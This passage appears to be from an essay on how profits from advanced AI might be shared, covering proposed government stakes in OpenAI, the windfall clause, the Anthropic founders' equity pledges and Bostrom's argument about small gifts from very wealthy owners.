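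Another worry, raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), is that the state would have a conflict of interest if it owned part of the companies it regulates. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion and a 50% stake about $43 billion. The first loss is small for the federal government, but the second might make officials hesitate to issue the order. Officials could also favour companies part-owned by the state when deciding which models to delay.

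Companies could use a government stake as insurance. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making profits. For example, if shareholders see a 10% risk that a government takes the whole company, then, leaving other risks aside, giving up a 5% stake is worthwhile if it lowers that risk below about 5.3%. A 94.7% chance of keeping 95% of the company is worth about as much as a 90% chance of keeping all of it.

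By early December 2026, OpenAI and the government had announced no agreement on a stake, and Congress had not passed Sanders's bill. In Malaysia, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had told two ministries to study an AI wealth fund and said he agreed with Sanders in principle. Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* notes that his government had not said who would pay for it. The European Commission has proposed a €50 billion fund to buy stakes in technology companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*. The fund is meant to keep those companies in Europe rather than to pay citizens.

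### Promises to share a windfall

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause, a contract in which an AI developer promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. The promise costs little when it is made, because such a profit looks unlikely and nobody yet knows which company will earn it. In their illustrative schedule, the percentage given away rises as profit grows relative to world output, and each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

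| Yearly profit, as a fraction of world output | At present world output | Fraction given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of 5% of world output, or $5.5 trillion, would give away about $890 billion, or 16% of its profit. The developers in Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, with profits of $100 billion each, would give away nothing. So the clause matters only if a developer makes extremely large profits, and even then shareholders keep most of them. OpenAI's original profit cap, by contrast, would have taken everything above the limit.

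No leading AI developer has publicly adopted a windfall clause. One that did could still delay paying for a long time by spending all its revenue on chips and research. It might then report no profit while its value and power kept growing.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each personally pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as *Fortune* reported when the company filed to go public. At the offer price of $83 a share, their combined holdings were worth about $141 billion, so the pledges covered about $113 billion. If Anthropic came to own 5% of the world's capital without further dilution, the founders' holdings would correspond to about 130 million galaxies. After giving away 80%, they would have 26 million left, or nearly 4 million each.

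The pledge therefore makes a great difference to the recipients but changes the founders' place among the world's owners much less. The founders also keep control of Anthropic and can choose the recipients, whereas voters have at least some influence over how a government spends tax revenue.

### Whether a small gift would be enough

Bostrom argues that even very unequal ownership might leave everyone rich. In his example, someone who owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them could give every person now alive about ten solar systems. The arithmetic holds, since 0.1% of 1,000 galaxies is one galaxy, and dividing its stars among 8 billion people gives each person about six if it has 50 billion stars, 12 if it has 100 billion and 50 if it has 400 billion.

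Bostrom's argument works even if only one owner is generous. If there were 1,000 such owners and each independently had a 1% chance of making the gift, the chance that at least one would make it is over 99.99%. Real owners would influence one another, so the true chance could be much lower.

The calculation counts only people who are alive today. If the population grew by 1% a year for 1,000 years, it would be about 21,000 times as large, and about 2,000 people would share each star. They might still live comfortably, since the Sun gives off far more energy than 2,000 people could use. Over longer periods, either population growth would have to stop or the gifts would have to keep growing.

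An owner who gave away 1% of a fortune every year would fall behind equally thrifty owners who gave nothing, and people who had never given would eventually own most of the world's wealth. One large early gift avoids this problem, provided the recipients can keep what they receive.

Some wants depend on having more than other people, so more stars would not satisfy them. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach. If everyone became a thousand times richer, the beach would still go to the highest bidder, and someone with ten solar systems could not outbid the owner of a thousand galaxies. The same is true of being the most admired person in a city or having the largest say in a decision. Bostrom's point still holds for food, health, housing and time, because people can have enough of these without anyone else having less than they do.

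Relying on the rich also leaves everyone else without a remedy if the rich stop giving. Trammell and Ho describe a possible arrangement in which robot owners cooperate with one another only as long as each makes a yearly gift to the public. Such a custom could last, but a dispute or a new bargain among the owners could end it at any time. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on it.

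People who lived on gifts might also lose political power, which would make it harder to replace the gifts with a right. Trammell and Patel think people could keep a say in government even if production no longer needed them, because the ability to cause great damage, for example with engineered viruses, is also a form of power. A critic replied in a comment on their essay that a virus kills people but does little harm to a state run by machines. Such a state would also have a reason to want fewer people who could make a virus.

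Trammell and Ho offer a more hopeful comparison. Nearly every rich country has for generations made large payments to people whose work it does not need, above all the elderly. But pensioners can vote, and the officials and soldiers who would have to enforce an end to pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves.
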